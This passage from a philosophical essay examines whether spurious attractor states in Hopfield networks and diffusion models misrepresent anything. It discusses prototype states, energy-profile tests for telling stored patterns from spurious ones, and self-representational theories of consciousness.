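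Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, took this further with simulated networks of 32,000 units. As they stored more examples, the network first held them as ordinary memories and then lost them. The features then became stable, and later the lost examples became stable again. New combinations of the same features became stable at the same point, although the network had never stored them, which suggests that it had not simply regained its memories.

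Kalaj and colleagues explain this through mixtures. An example built from three features is a majority mixture of those features or their mirror images. Once the features behave like stored patterns, their mixtures are stable for the same reason that a mixture of A, B and C is. If so, examples built from more features should need more training examples, and in the simulations they did. Calculations for mixtures of three, five and seven features closely matched the points where new examples became stable.

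To test a new example, the researchers started the network in that exact vector and checked whether it stayed there. Staying there is good evidence that the example is a settled state, but the test does not measure how much damage to a cue the network could repair.

A state like this is more naturally read as representing a possible individual than a category. If a network had stored many faces built from common features, a stranger's face might be as stable as a stored one. The state would accurately describe the stranger, but a program that took its stability as a sign that the network had stored the face would be wrong.

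### States that leave one example out

A prototype state need not represent all its examples in the same way. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a different rule for setting the weights. An older method, the pseudo-inverse rule, uses the measured overlaps between stored patterns to cancel the interference they cause. It cancels so much that each example keeps its own settled state and no archetype emerges. The new rule cancels only the average overlap expected between examples of the same archetype, so the weights keep some of what those examples share.

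They define a network as generalising if it settles into a state that overlaps more with the archetype than with any single example. They found three kinds of state that meet this condition.

| State | Overlap with the examples of one archetype |
|---|---|
| Fully symmetric | The same with all of them |
| Class representative | Higher with one than with the rest |
| Outlier excluding, or "leave-one-out" | Lower with one than with the rest |

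In the main simulations, each archetype had four examples, and each unit of an example had a 12.5% chance of being flipped. The network had 8,192 units, started in an archetype and updated without noise until it settled. The overlaps matched the theory almost perfectly at low loads (few patterns per unit), and less well near the loads where a kind of state disappears.

Ties probably help explain the lopsided states. At about 7% of units here, the four examples split two against two, so they give a perfectly symmetric state no direction at those units. Giving one example more or less influence than the other three breaks the tie, much as a third pattern stabilises a mixture of two. Cleaner or more numerous examples favour the symmetric state.

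All three kinds of state are metastable, meaning that deeper energy minima exist elsewhere. This hardly matters in a large network, because the time noise takes to push the network out of such a state grows exponentially with the number of units.

The leave-one-out states make it harder to say what a prototype state represents. Suppose the zoologist stores records of four foxes, and the network settles into a state that fits three of them better than the fourth. That state could represent foxes in general or just those three. Its overlap with the archetype hardly helps to decide which, since Benedetti and colleagues found almost the same overlap for all three kinds of state.

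### Spurious images from diffusion models

Similar states appear in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) treats training such a model as storing images and generating an image as trying to recall one. It shows that, for an ideal model that has learned its training images exactly, the energy has almost the same form as that of a modern Hopfield network. With only two images and enough noise, the energy can have a single low point between them, just as the one-unit network settled at 0 when its stored patterns were +1 and −1.

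Real models are not ideal, so Pham and colleagues looked for such states by checking for duplicates. They reasoned that a basin produces repeats because generation can start from different noise and end in the same place. They counted a generated image as memorised if it nearly duplicated a training image, as spurious if it nearly duplicated another generated image but no training image, and as generalised if it duplicated neither.

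The researchers trained models on four collections of small images, using 38 training-set sizes per collection, from two images up to the whole set. They then had each model generate four times as many images as it had trained on. Models trained on little data mostly produced copies, while those trained on a lot mostly produced new images. Spurious images were most common at the transition between the two.

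To estimate the size of a basin, the researchers added noise to a generated image and measured how much the model could remove and still return to that image. Memorised images had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, while the basins of generalised images were close to zero in size. A simpler experiment with points on a circle shows why. A model trained on two points returned those points, and one trained on nine had begun to form energy minima where there was no training point. With 1,000 training points, the energy was low around the whole circle, so no point had a separate basin.

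One spurious image shows a shirt with a single sleeve. The model generated it more than once, although it matched none of the training images, which included many shirts with two sleeves and many with none. It also does not look like a simple average, which would presumably have two faint sleeves. Pham and colleagues warn against assuming that spurious states are mixtures. A state is spurious if it has a basin and is not in the training set, however the model builds it from the training data.

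Pham's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, repeats the warning and suggests that a model may combine local pieces of different training images. It also compares generating four and eight images per training image. The larger samples contained more spurious images near the peak, as expected if some images that seemed unique had not repeated yet. The rise and fall remained, but whether an image counts as spurious or generalised depends partly on how many images one generates.

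The thesis extends the work to language models that restore sentences in which some words have been randomly changed. As the training set grew, the models became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they did both equally well. Because these tests start from damaged sentences, they provide evidence of basins around unseen examples, which the Hopfield network test could not do because it used exact vectors.

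Pham describes spurious states as the first signs that a model can generalise, but says that the thesis does not prove they cause generalisation. More training data might produce both, with the spurious states appearing first. The duplicate test also does not measure image quality, so a poor picture of a shirt can count as generalised because it matches nothing else.

### One state, two questions

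Suppose the zoologist has stored 100 fox records with p = 0.2, and the network settles into the archetype. About one feature in five is wrong if the zoologist wanted the record of the fox trapped on Monday, but every feature is right if the zoologist wanted to know what foxes are typically like. The state's content can be the same in both cases, but its target is an individual in the first and a category in the second.

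People's answers can work the same way. In the word-list experiments, "sleep" is a wrong answer when people are asked which words were on the list, but it describes very well what those words had in common.

Treating the archetype as a memory of Monday's fox would also be strange because the archetype hardly depends on that fox. Subtracting the fox's record from the weights lowers the archetype's strength only from 36 to about 35.6, so the network would settle there even if the zoologist had never trapped Monday's fox. A mixture of A, B and C, by contrast, loses its stability when any one of the three is removed. The archetype gets four out of five of the fox's features right, but that accuracy comes from the other foxes, so by Robins's test of retained information it barely counts as misremembering Monday's fox.

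Some unstored states are inaccurate even when compared with a category instead of a single memory. The animal with no fur that lays eggs differs from the fox in two features and from the majority pattern of the three animals in four features, so it describes the group even worse than it describes the fox. The one-sleeved shirt is neither a copy of a training image nor a typical shirt.

### What fixes the target

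The target depends on how the network's output is used. The zoologist can use the same network to look for one fox or to describe foxes in general. A program might use the output to retrieve a particular fox's medical record or to decide which enclosure suits foxes. In the simulations, the researchers made the examples from an archetype, but that doesn't by itself make the archetype the target.

Even without a user, a history of learning might give the archetype its content. On Shea's theory, the archetype can have content about the species if feedback rewards a program for identifying the right one. Ryder's account also suits prototype states better than ordinary mixtures. The kind *fox* explains why the features in the records go together, but nothing similar explains the majority pattern in the codes of three unrelated articles.

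Both accounts still leave open whether the state stands for a wider or a narrower category. Records of red foxes are also records of foxes and of mammals, and their majority may be fairly close to what is typical of each. Some models avoid this problem because the categories are given in advance. In the model by Benedetti and colleagues, someone has to assign each example to its archetype before the rule can set the weights. They suggest that an animal could group examples that arrive close together in time or in the same context. They also mention grouping by similarity, but then a different standard of similarity could produce different categories.

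### Choosing the target afterwards

This flexibility makes it easy to explain errors away. Every group of stored patterns has a majority vector, as McAlister and colleagues point out, and many settled states are the majority vector of some group. Anyone who chooses the category after seeing where the network settles can count almost any failure as a correct representation of some category. The librarian could say that a mixture of three article codes correctly represents "articles of that sort", but no reader asked for that and the fetching program cannot use it.

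McAlister and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when scoring their own experiments. With several archetypes in the network, they picked out the most common final states, one for each archetype, and measured the distance from each state to the nearest archetype. They acknowledge that this requires knowing in advance how many prototypes to expect. But when prototypes formed, these states were far more common than the rest, so the number was not arbitrary.

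Prototype states and mixtures of unrelated patterns also differ in energy, regardless of what anyone calls them. The strength formula gives the sum of the squared overlaps with the examples, the same quantity that sets the energy of a mixture. For the 100 fox records, this sum is 36 at the archetype and only about 14 at any one record, so the archetype is much deeper. A mixture of three unrelated patterns is shallower than the patterns it combines. A deep prototype state is therefore evidence that the stored patterns have something in common, but not that the zoologist was asking about it.

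The zoologist therefore has to choose the target before the network runs, and keep it even if the result is less convenient. If the target is the typical fox, the network makes an error when it settles into an exact record of Monday's fox. It has retrieved that record perfectly, but the record differs from the typical fox in about one feature out of five.

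## Whether a network can tell a spurious state from a stored one

When the zoologist wants the typical fox and the network settles into Monday's fox, the zoologist can compare the two and find the mistake, but nothing in the network makes that comparison. Some philosophers hold that a system represents something only if it can detect its own errors. If they are right, the misrepresentations described so far exist only for the librarian, the zoologist or the researcher.

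### Errors that a system can detect

Bickhard argues for this requirement in *Interaction and Representation*. A state represents something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system, and not just for an observer. It can be false for the system only if the system could, at least potentially, detect that it is false. Bickhard also argues that a system can learn from its errors only if they affect what it does next, so if it cannot detect them, whatever looks like learning must have been built in.

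Function-based theories of content do not meet this requirement. On these theories, a frog that snaps at a pebble makes an error because of what evolution selected its brain states to do. But the frog cannot compare its present state with its evolutionary history, so only an observer could find the error. Bickhard also describes a molecule that docks on a cell and triggers useful activity inside it. A poison that mimics the molecule triggers the same activity and may harm the cell, but Bickhard sees no reason to say the cell has misrepresented the poison.

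Checking a representation directly against the world would require a second representation of the world, which could also be wrong. In Bickhard's solution, the system anticipates the internal state that an action should produce. A frog about to flick its tongue might anticipate the state that normally follows eating. If it ends up in a different state, the mismatch is internal to the frog and can change what it does next.

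Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, argue that a state has the content it does partly because its errors can be detected. On their view, a thought represents snakes and not ropes because someone who has that thought when seeing a rope could later discover the mistake. They simulated a small network with units for "salt" and "sugar", and error units that become active when an expected feature is missing or an unexpected one is present. If white grains activate the "salt" unit but do not taste salty, the error units suppress it. They argue that a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, by contrast, has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it may have learned only to detect wrinkles, which are present.

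The main reply is that the requirement is too strong. In *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, Hacohen and Aizawa argue that it is also unmotivated, and that it excludes representations that researchers have proposed to explain visual illusions. The moon illusion suggests how this could happen, since it persists even in someone who has measured the moon and knows better. The visual system seems to misrepresent the moon without correcting the error. If a defender replies that the whole person detects the error, then whether a state represents anything depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The library example has the same problem, since a reader who gets the wrong article can complain.

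Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, treat error detection as evidence that a state has content and as a way to help determine what that content is. This is more plausible than making error detection a condition for having content, because it allows for errors that go undetected. They add that some systems correct themselves by simple feedback, without sensitivity to content. Checking a model against several sources of feedback is better evidence, because it is sensitive to whether the model is accurate.

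### Energy profiles

A Hopfield network has no error units, but its settled states do differ in a way that could serve as a warning. Multiplying a unit's value by its field gives the unit's stability, which is positive if the field supports the unit's present value. Listing the stabilities in order gives the state's energy profile. (Researchers usually reverse the sign, so that a stable unit has negative energy.)

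| Settled state of the eight-unit network | Stability of its units | Least stable divided by most stable |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.625 at all eight | 1 |
| Any mixture | 0.125 at six, 1.125 at two | 0.11 |

The mixture's profile is uneven because its three patterns agree at only two units. In a large network with few stored patterns, the missing self-connections hardly matter, and the ratio for an equal mixture depends only on how many patterns it combines. The ratio is 1/3 for three patterns and 1/5 for five, because the push on a unit is strongest where all the patterns agree and weakest where the majority leads by only one pattern.

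As a network stores more patterns, interference makes the profiles of stored patterns uneven too. McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, compared the ten least stable units with the ten most stable in a 100-unit network that had stored five patterns. The ratio was 0.496 for one stored pattern and 0.138 for a spurious state.

Simpler measures work only when the load is low. In McCallum's example with five patterns, every stored pattern had a lower total energy than every spurious state. With 14, most spurious states had lower energy than the stored patterns. Basin size also became unreliable at the higher load. McCallum found that the settling time from a random start did not separate the two kinds of state, although Hopfield had suggested in 1982 that the way a network settles might reveal spurious states.

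### Where to put the cut-off

Robins and McCallum (2004) introduced the test based on energy profiles in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*. (This is Anthony Robins, a computer scientist, not the philosopher of memory.) In networks of 32 units, the ratio separated learned states from spurious ones, but the best cut-off varied between networks.

McCallum found that a cut-off that worked well for one number of stored patterns could work poorly for another. In the example with five stored patterns, a cut-off of 0.4 classified every state correctly. In the one with 14, a suitable cut-off was 0.2, which let through only one spurious state. But when McCallum applied 0.2 to networks that had stored only four patterns, just over half the accepted states were stored patterns. Someone who knows how many patterns a network has stored can choose a better cut-off,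 but they can't get that number from the settled state.

The test works better with delta learning, a rule that changes the weights only where a unit would take the wrong value. Adding noise during training makes the rule strengthen units that are close to flipping. Once such a network had learned a few patterns, 98–99% of the states with a ratio above 0.2 were stored patterns, although the test missed about 16% of the stable stored patterns. Raising the cut-off to 0.25 removed nearly all the false positives, but the test then missed about 30% of the stable stored patterns.

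*Hopfield networks as a model of prototype-based category learning* (Gorman, Robins and Knott, 2017) extended the method to prototype states and found that the ratio could distinguish them from both stored patterns and other spurious states. However, with a second prototype, none of the test runs settled within 1,000 steps. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025) attributes this mainly to the learning rule, which treats a prototype as a failed attempt to recall an example and weakens it.

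McAlister and colleagues trained classifiers on the whole profile instead of a single ratio. Their standard networks had 256 units and stored 100 noisy examples of each of 20 prototypes, made by flipping each unit of the prototype with a 20% chance. The classifiers learned from labelled profiles from 10 networks, then classified states from 100 others. In a typical result, a classifier correctly identified 95.6% of prototypes, 74.1% of stored examples and 99.2% of other spurious states.

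However, prototypes were so rare that only about 3% of the states the classifier labelled as prototypes were prototypes. Most of the others were stored examples. This matters less if one only tests settled states, because the stored examples were unstable. Excluding them leaves 6,552 states labelled as prototypes, of which 2,869 (44%) were labelled correctly, still too few for the label to be trustworthy.

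The classifiers were also less reliable on networks unlike those used to train them. Classifiers trained on networks with 10 prototypes did worse on networks with 20, where the profiles of prototypes and spurious states were more alike. When each unit of an example had a 30% chance of flipping, even the prototypes were unstable on average, and most classifiers trained on these unstable prototypes did badly on stable ones. The ratio was usually less accurate than the other methods but handled this change better. Prototypes were also hard to distinguish from the stored patterns of ordinary networks, because both have flat profiles.

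### What a flat profile leaves open

No classifier could fully solve this last problem, because the weights and the settled state don't always show whether a state was stored. Storing the eight vectors that differ from A at exactly one unit produces the same weights as storing A four times. In both cases, every unit in state A has a stability of 3.5 and the ratio is 1. The profile also can't distinguish A from its mirror image, not-A, because it is always identical for both.

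The profile depends on what was stored, though, as well as on the vector. McCallum shows that when a network stores three patterns, the patterns and their mixtures can swap roles. Suppose the librarian clears the eight-unit network and stores three of its old mixtures, +++−+−−−, ++−+−+−− and +−++−−+−. The patterns A, B and C are then mixtures of these. The ratio for A falls from 1 to 0.11, although its vector is still ++++−−−−.

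A more basic limit is that the ratio does not measure whether the result is what the reader wanted. When a request for B ends in A, the ratio is 1 and does not reveal the error. But a program that has learned from feedback to pair the mixture −+++−−−+ with shelf 12 can fetch the right article even though the ratio is 0.11, so rejecting every state with a low ratio would make the library worse.

Even a perfect test for stored patterns would therefore not meet Bickhard's requirement, which concerns false states rather than unstored ones. The program that learns from feedback comes closer. Suppose it anticipates a signal that the reader has accepted the article. If the reader sends the article back, the signal does not arrive, and the program can change its pairing. It would detect a wrong article this way whether the network had settled into a mixture or a stored pattern.

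### Tests inside the system

In the studies of energy profiles, researchers ran the test from outside the network, and they needed a list of the stored patterns to label the classifiers' training data. Each unit in a Hopfield network responds to its own field, but no unit compares its stability with that of the others. McAlister and colleagues suggest that a brain might make this comparison through competition that picks out the strongest and weakest stabilities.

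An engineer can build a different test into the network. Gascuel, Moobed and Weinfeld (1994), in *An Internal Mechanism for Detecting Parasite Attractors in a Hopfield Network*, used cyclic redundancy codes, which computers also use to find errors in transmitted data. The method calculates extra values from each pattern and stores them with it. If the extra values in a settled state do not match the rest of the state, that state is not a stored pattern. They designed the mechanism for a chip, so that the network would not need a separate computer to check its answers, and describe its use in a system of several networks that classifies handwritten digits.

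A simplified version for the library would add a ninth unit, whose value in each stored pattern is the product of units 1 and 2. This is +1 for A and B and −1 for C. In the mixture of A, not-B and not-C, the ninth unit takes the majority of +1, −1 and +1, which is +1. But units 1 and 2 of the mixture are −1 and +1, so their product is −1, and the mismatch shows that the librarian did not store this state. The same check detects every mirror image of a stored pattern, which the energy profile cannot do. However, the mixture +++−+−−− passes the check, so a reliable code needs more than one check value. The check also does not detect when the network retrieves A but the reader wanted B.

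Ruppin and Yeshurun, in *An Attractor Neural Network Model of Recall and Recognition* (1990), used settling time to distinguish stored states from spurious ones. In their model, recall succeeds if the network settles into the stored pattern nearest the cue. Recognition succeeds if the network settles within a time limit, whichever state it reaches. They expected spurious states to take longer to reach because their basins are shallower.

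Settling time depends heavily on how many units need correcting. In a network of 500 units that updates one random unit at a time, an update rarely picks a wrong unit when few are left. Ruppin and Yeshurun calculated that correcting 10 of 20 wrong units takes about 500 × ln 2, or 347 updates, and their simulations took 300 to 400. They also found that settling slowed as the network stored more patterns, so recognition could fail while the memories were still stable.

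McCallum's finding that settling time did not indicate whether a state was stored does not directly contradict this model, because McCallum started from random states, whereas a recognition test usually starts close to a memory. But speed is still a poor test. If the cue is already the mixture −+++−−−+, the eight-unit network settles immediately, and a test based on a time limit would count the mixture as recognised. From the cue −+++−−−−, the network flips exactly one unit whether it ends in A or in the mixture.

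### Weakening spurious states without finding them

A designer can also reduce a network's spurious states without identifying them, using a method called unlearning that John Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed in 1983. The network settles from a random state, and the designer then applies the Hebbian rule in reverse, subtracting a small fraction of the settled state's contribution from the weights. The designer repeats this many times and treats every settled state the same way, whether or not it was stored.

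The energy profile helps explain how this can favour stored patterns. Suppose the designer subtracts one fifth of a contribution whenever the eight-unit network settles. This lowers the stability of every unit in the settled state by 0.2 × 7/8 = 0.175. If the network settled in the mixture −+++−−−+, the stability of its six weakest units falls from 0.125 to −0.05, so the mixture is no longer stable. If it settled in A, the stability of every unit falls from 0.625 to 0.45, so A remains stable. Unlearning the mixture also strengthens A at units 1 and 8, where the two differ, though it weakens A slightly elsewhere.

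Too much unlearning destroys memories as well. Four such subtractions after settling in A would leave every unit with a stability of −0.075. McCallum reports that the right amount depends on how similar the stored patterns are, which is usually unknown in advance. Unlearning after each new pattern helped at first, but performance declined as the network kept learning. Storing a large block of patterns and then unlearning kept more of them stable, but their basins became tiny, so the network could hardly repair a damaged cue.

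Unlearning does not meet Bickhard's requirement either. Spurious states disappear because their margins are smaller than those of stored states, and no part of the procedure responds differently to the two kinds.

### From a difference to a signal

Ruppin and Yeshurun interpret a settled state that is not a memory as "failure of recall". In a footnote, they suggest two ways it could come to mean this. Stored patterns may form connections with patterns elsewhere during learning, while spurious states have no such connections and so are meaningless. Alternatively, every recalled state may also go through the recognition test, which rejects the spurious ones.

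These answers correspond to two versions of the library. In the first, the fetching program finds no entry for −+++−−−+ and stops without fetching an article, but nothing in the library represents the state as unstored. In the second, a separate process tests the state and sends the program a signal to reject it. That signal could represent the state as unstored, because the program uses it to reject the state.

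The same is true of the energy profile. A ratio of 0.11 carries information about how the state arose, just as tree rings carry information about how a tree grew, but neither represents anything until something uses it.

McCallum used the ratio in pseudorehearsal, a method that protects old memories while a network learns new ones. Before learning a new pattern, the network settles from many random starts. It then learns the new pattern while relearning the states it reached. This helped even when McCallum excluded all the old stored patterns from the relearned states, probably because the spurious states preserve information about the patterns they combine. Using the ratio to distinguish stored patterns from spurious states improved the method further, and the network could then hold about 0.3 patterns per unit.

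Here the ratio has a consumer, because it affects what the network relearns. On a theory such as Shea's, a high ratio could represent that a settled state was stored, since the correlation between the two helps explain why the procedure preserves memories. If a spurious state had a high ratio, the procedure would treat it as a memory and strengthen it. The ratio would then misrepresent the state's origin, even if the state itself had no content that could be false.

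## Whether a settled state could represent itself

McCallum's procedure marks a state as stored using a ratio that is about the state but separate from it. On the self reading, the settled state already represents itself, so no separate signal is needed. This is an unusual view of a neural network, but several philosophers hold a similar view of conscious experience.

### Conscious states that represent themselves

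Someone who looks at a blue sky is conscious of the sky and also, less prominently, of seeing it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano described this second consciousness as "given alongside" the first (quoted in Kidd 2009, *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*). Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. In higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, a separate mental state represents the seeing and thereby makes it conscious. In self-representational, or same-order, theories, the seeing represents both the sky and itself.

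Uriah Kriegel defends the second kind of theory with a dilemma. If the separate state is unconscious, it is hard to explain how we know that we are aware of our experiences. If it is conscious, it needs a third state to represent it, and so on without end. A state that represents itself needs no further state. In Robert Van Gulick's version, the brain integrates a state into a larger, globally connected one, and the organisation of that larger state supplies its awareness of itself.

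According to Levine's review of Kriegel's book, its central thesis is that a mental state is "for" its subject, in the way that experiences are, if and only if it represents itself non-derivatively, specifically and essentially. Non-derivative content cannot come from a user, so the librarian could not meet this condition by deciding that A stands for A. To represent itself specifically, the state must pick out itself in particular. The description "a settled state" is too general because it fits 14 states of the eight-unit network. To represent itself essentially, the state must do so as "this very state", not through a description that happens to fit only that state, such as "the last state the network reached on Monday". The thesis covers only mental states, so a network state could perhaps meet all three conditions without being conscious.

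A settled state looks like a candidate for self-representation because the feedback among its units keeps it in place. There are at least three ways to argue from this that the state represents itself.

### A state that regenerates itself

The value of unit 1 in state A can be calculated from the other seven units. The field they produce on it is 0.625, so its value must be +1. The same calculation gives the correct value for every unit of A, but for only six units of the cue −+++−−−−, because units 1 and 8 do not match their fields. Given the weights, the parts of a settled state therefore carry information about one another that the parts of the cue do not, so the self reading amounts to more than the truism that everything is identical to itself.

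Regeneration also suggests an answer to one of Levine's objections. Levine argues that because states do not cause themselves, causal theories imply that either everything represents itself or nothing does. A defender of causal theories could reply that when the network rests in A, being in A at one moment helps cause it to be in A at the next.

But then the cause is an earlier state and the effect is a later one. At most, the later state represents the earlier one, as a photocopy might represent the original page. Even if the two states are identical, that does not make either one represent itself.

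It is also too weak to require only that the update rule leave the state unchanged. If all the weights are zero, every state is settled, even though no unit influences another. A defender should therefore require that each unit's field actively support its value. A, B and C meet this requirement, but so does every mixture.

Van Gulick's appeal to integration also does not distinguish settled states from other states, because every unit influences every other in all 256 states. Wide influence does not seem to be enough for self-awareness anyway. Kidd discusses an example from Josh Weisberg in which jealousy affects a person's moods, judgements and heart rate, although the person is not aware of being jealous.

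### A state that displays itself

The word "swan" normally refers to a bird, but inside quotation marks it can refer to itself by appearing there, without any description. *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought* (Picciuto, 2011) proposes that conscious states work similarly. One component means roughly "this state", and the other is the perceptual state itself, which takes the place of the quoted word. Picciuto adapts the idea from David Papineau, who had used it to explain how people think about experiences that are already conscious.

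A settled state, A, seems well suited to representing itself. An engineer who wants to know which vector the network has reached can read A directly, without needing a description of it. A state that the network only passes through might be gone before anyone could read it.

However, a word can be displayed without being quoted. If someone paints "Swan" on the side of a boat, the word is on display but it names the boat. Quoting a word also requires a marker, such as quotation marks. Picciuto points out that the marker need not surround the word, since underlining it or putting a "q" in front could serve the same purpose. State A has no such marker, because all eight of its units belong to the vector on display.

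The librarian could add a switch. When it is off, the program looks up the article that the vector stands for. When it is on, the program copies the vector into a log as a specimen of the network's output, and the state and the switch together might then count as a quotation. But the switch would work just as well for the cue −+++−−−− or any other vector, since settling only keeps the vector still long enough for the program to copy it.

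### A part that represents the whole

In Kriegel's account, a conscious state has two parts. When someone sees a tomato, one part represents the tomato and the other represents the first part. Kriegel suggests that the brain binds the two parts much as it binds the colour and shape of an object, perhaps by making the relevant cells fire in synchrony. The second part represents the first directly and the whole state indirectly, just as a picture of the front of a house represents the front directly and the house indirectly.

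The eight-unit network is a good parallel. In each of its 14 settled states, the last four units are the first four in reverse order with their signs changed. For example, A is ++++ followed by −−−−, and the mixture is −+++ followed by −−−+. Anyone who knows this rule can work out a whole settled state from its first half. The rule fails for the cue −+++−−−−, because its first half implies that unit 8 is +1, but unit 8 is −1.

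On this version, a state can misrepresent itself only before the network settles, because the halves of a settled state always match.

A weakness of the parallel is that the second half carries just as much information about the first. Kriegel's theory requires one part to represent the other, and a correlation that holds equally in both directions cannot explain why only the first half would represent the second. No process in the network uses the first half as a report on the second, since each unit responds to units in both halves.

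Levine's first objection to Kriegel is that someone who sees the front of a house may represent the rest of it in a separate thought, in which case the picture or visual state never represented the whole. Similarly, an observer who infers the last four units from the first four does so without using the network. Levine's second objection is that physically connecting two parts does not combine their contents. If the contents stay separate, there seem to be two states, and if they merge, it is unclear why the result still has two parts. The 28 weights connect the halves of A without making either half about the other.

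### Applying the three versions to a mixture

Suppose, despite these objections, that settling is enough for a state to represent itself. Then the mixture −+++−−−+ also represents itself, because it has settled. Each version of the self reading gives the same result for the mixture as for A.

| | A, a stored pattern | −+++−−−+, a mixture | −+++−−−−, the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units whose value follows from the other seven | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
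| Vector that a quotation would display | ++++−−−− | −+++−−−+ | −+++−−−− |
| Does the first half fit the second? | Yes | Yes | No |

The mixture therefore does not misrepresent itself. If its content is the vector −+++−−−+, that content is true because the network is in that state. The same is true of every settled state, including glassy ones. Even the one-unit network that settles at 0 from every cue would represent itself perfectly, although its state carries no information about which cue it received.

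To avoid this result, a defender has to deny that settling is enough, since the mixture has settled. The defender could say that only stored patterns represent themselves, but then a state's history explains its content, and settling does not. The same vector could also stop representing itself without changing, as A would if the librarian stored three of the old mixtures instead.

A unit's margin measures how firmly the network holds it in a state, not how accurately that state represents anything. So even if self-representation comes in degrees, larger margins wouldn't show that A represents itself better than the mixture does. The margins also don't consistently favor A, since six of the mixture's units have much smaller margins than A's, but the other two have larger margins than any unit in A.

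The argument leaves open whether settled states represent themselves, but it shows that self-representation cannot help explain the difference between a successful recall and a spurious state. If settled states do represent themselves, a mixture always represents itself accurately, even when it misrepresents the fox or fails to give the reader an article.

### Whether infallibility is a defect

Theories of representation usually have to allow for error, so a content that could never be false looks suspicious. Some philosophers, however, want a theory of consciousness to include contents that are guaranteed to be true.

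They want it because higher-order theories have trouble with misrepresentation. Picciuto describes someone whose visual state represents a circle and whose higher-order state wrongly represents that visual state as representing a square. It is hard to say what the person's experience is like. If it is like seeing a square, the visual state seems to contribute nothing. In a more extreme case, the higher-order state occurs without the visual state, so it is unclear which state is the conscious one.

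In reply, Rosenthal accepts that the higher-order state alone determines what the experience is like. Gottlieb, in *On Ambitious Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, goes further and counts the higher-order state as the conscious state, because being in it makes the experience like something for the person. This deals with the extreme case but gives up the idea that a state becomes conscious when another state represents it.

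Weisberg argued in 2008 that self-representational theories still face the problem, even though they have only one state. In Kriegel's account, that state has two parts, and the second represents the first. The first part is guaranteed to exist whenever the whole does, but the second could still misrepresent it. Picciuto makes the same point about binding. Synchronous firing could join a state that represents a circle to one that represents it as representing a square. Levine doubts that Kriegel's account rules out even the extreme case, in which the second part occurs alone. If that could happen, Kriegel would still have to say what it would be like. Weisberg concluded that self-representational theories explain consciousness no better than higher-order ones do.

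Kidd replies that one kind of self-representational theory can exclude such errors, relying on the philosopher David Kaplan's analysis of the sentence "I am here now". Anyone who says this speaks truly, because the words pick out whoever is speaking and the place and time of speaking. Yet the speaker could have been somewhere else, so the sentence does not express a necessary truth. Kidd proposes that the self-directed part of a conscious state likewise represents the qualities of whatever state occurs with it. On this proposal, an error is logically possible but never occurs in the actual world.

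Kidd rejects a simpler theory in which the content of the self-representation is identical to its object. That theory makes a mismatch between content and object logically impossible, and Kidd thinks a scientific account of representation should treat accuracy as contingent. The simplest self reading fails by this standard because it makes the vector A its own content.

A version modelled on "I am here now" would do better. Suppose that by being in state A, the network represents that its units now hold the vector ++++−−−−. This is true but not necessarily true, because the network could have been in state B. In that case it would have represented that its units held B's vector, which would also have been true. So what the network represents is always true, whichever state it is in.

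This sort of infallibility is too easy to get. By the same reasoning, a coin lying heads up represents that it is lying heads up, and it could never be wrong. Kidd starts from an independent reason to think that experiences represent themselves, which is that people seem to be aware of their experiences as they have them. The guarantee that they do so correctly then explains why this awareness seems so intimate. There is no comparable reason to think that coins or Hopfield networks represent themselves. Infallibility need not count against a theory of consciousness, but it does not support the self reading.

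Quotation gives a stronger guarantee than Kidd's. According to Picciuto, it is "theoretically impossible" for the quoting part of a conscious state to diverge from its target, because the target is one of its components. But this guarantees only that the target is reproduced exactly. If a librarian writes that a reader typed "Vannier", the quotation is exact even though the reader misspelled Wannier's name. Picciuto allows for similar mistakes. A patient waiting for the dentist's drill may take a tickle for a pain, and Picciuto locates the error in the quoted state, not in the quoting. A quotation of −+++−−−+ would also be exact, but it would not show whether anything was wrong with the state.

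### A claim that could be false

Kidd also discusses Rocco Gennaro's theory, which treats basic self-awareness as infallible but introspection as fallible. Someone who reflects on their feelings may think they are angry when they are jealous. This thought can be false because it classifies the feeling rather than just displaying it. A network's representation of its own state could similarly be false only if it represented something further about the state, such as that it is a stored memory.

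The librarian could allow for this by adding a ninth unit, a flag, and setting it to + in each of the three stored patterns. Suppose the flag responds to the other eight units through Hebbian weights but has no influence on them. Its field is then the sum of the state's overlaps with A, B and C, and the flag takes the sign of that sum. If + means "stored" and − means "not stored", the flag labels 10 of the 14 settled states correctly.

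| Settled states | Sum of overlaps | Flag | Is the flag right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | + | Yes |
| Their three mirror images | −1 | − | Yes |
| Mixture of A, B and C | 1.5 | + | No |
| Three mixtures with one mirror image | 0.5 | + | No |
| Three mixtures with two mirror images | −0.5 | − | Yes |
| Mixture of all three mirror images | −1.5 | − | Yes |

The mixture of A, B and C, +++−+−−−, gets a stronger + than any stored pattern. A flag based on the energy profile would make different mistakes. It would reject all the mixtures but accept the mirror images.

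Like McCallum's ratio, the flag needs a consumer. Suppose the program that lists retrievable patterns adds a settled state to its list whenever the flag is +. The librarian designed the flag for this purpose, so on a consumer theory it can represent that the present state was stored. When the network settles into +++−+−−−, the program adds a pattern that nobody stored, because the flag misrepresents it as stored.

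The mixtures +++−+−−− and −+++−−−+ are equally accurate about themselves on every version of the self reading. The flag is wrong about the first and right about the second, so it can mark a difference that self-representation through settling cannot.

Kidd's comparison with "I am here now" helps explain what the flag can and cannot get wrong. The flag always applies to the vector in the other eight units, so it never lacks a target or picks out the wrong one. But what it conveys about that vector may be false, just as "I am in Paris now" is always about the speaker but may be false. Signals of this kind are not unusual. Millikan observes that a beaver's tail splash can represent the time at which it occurs, so a fact about the signal is part of its message.

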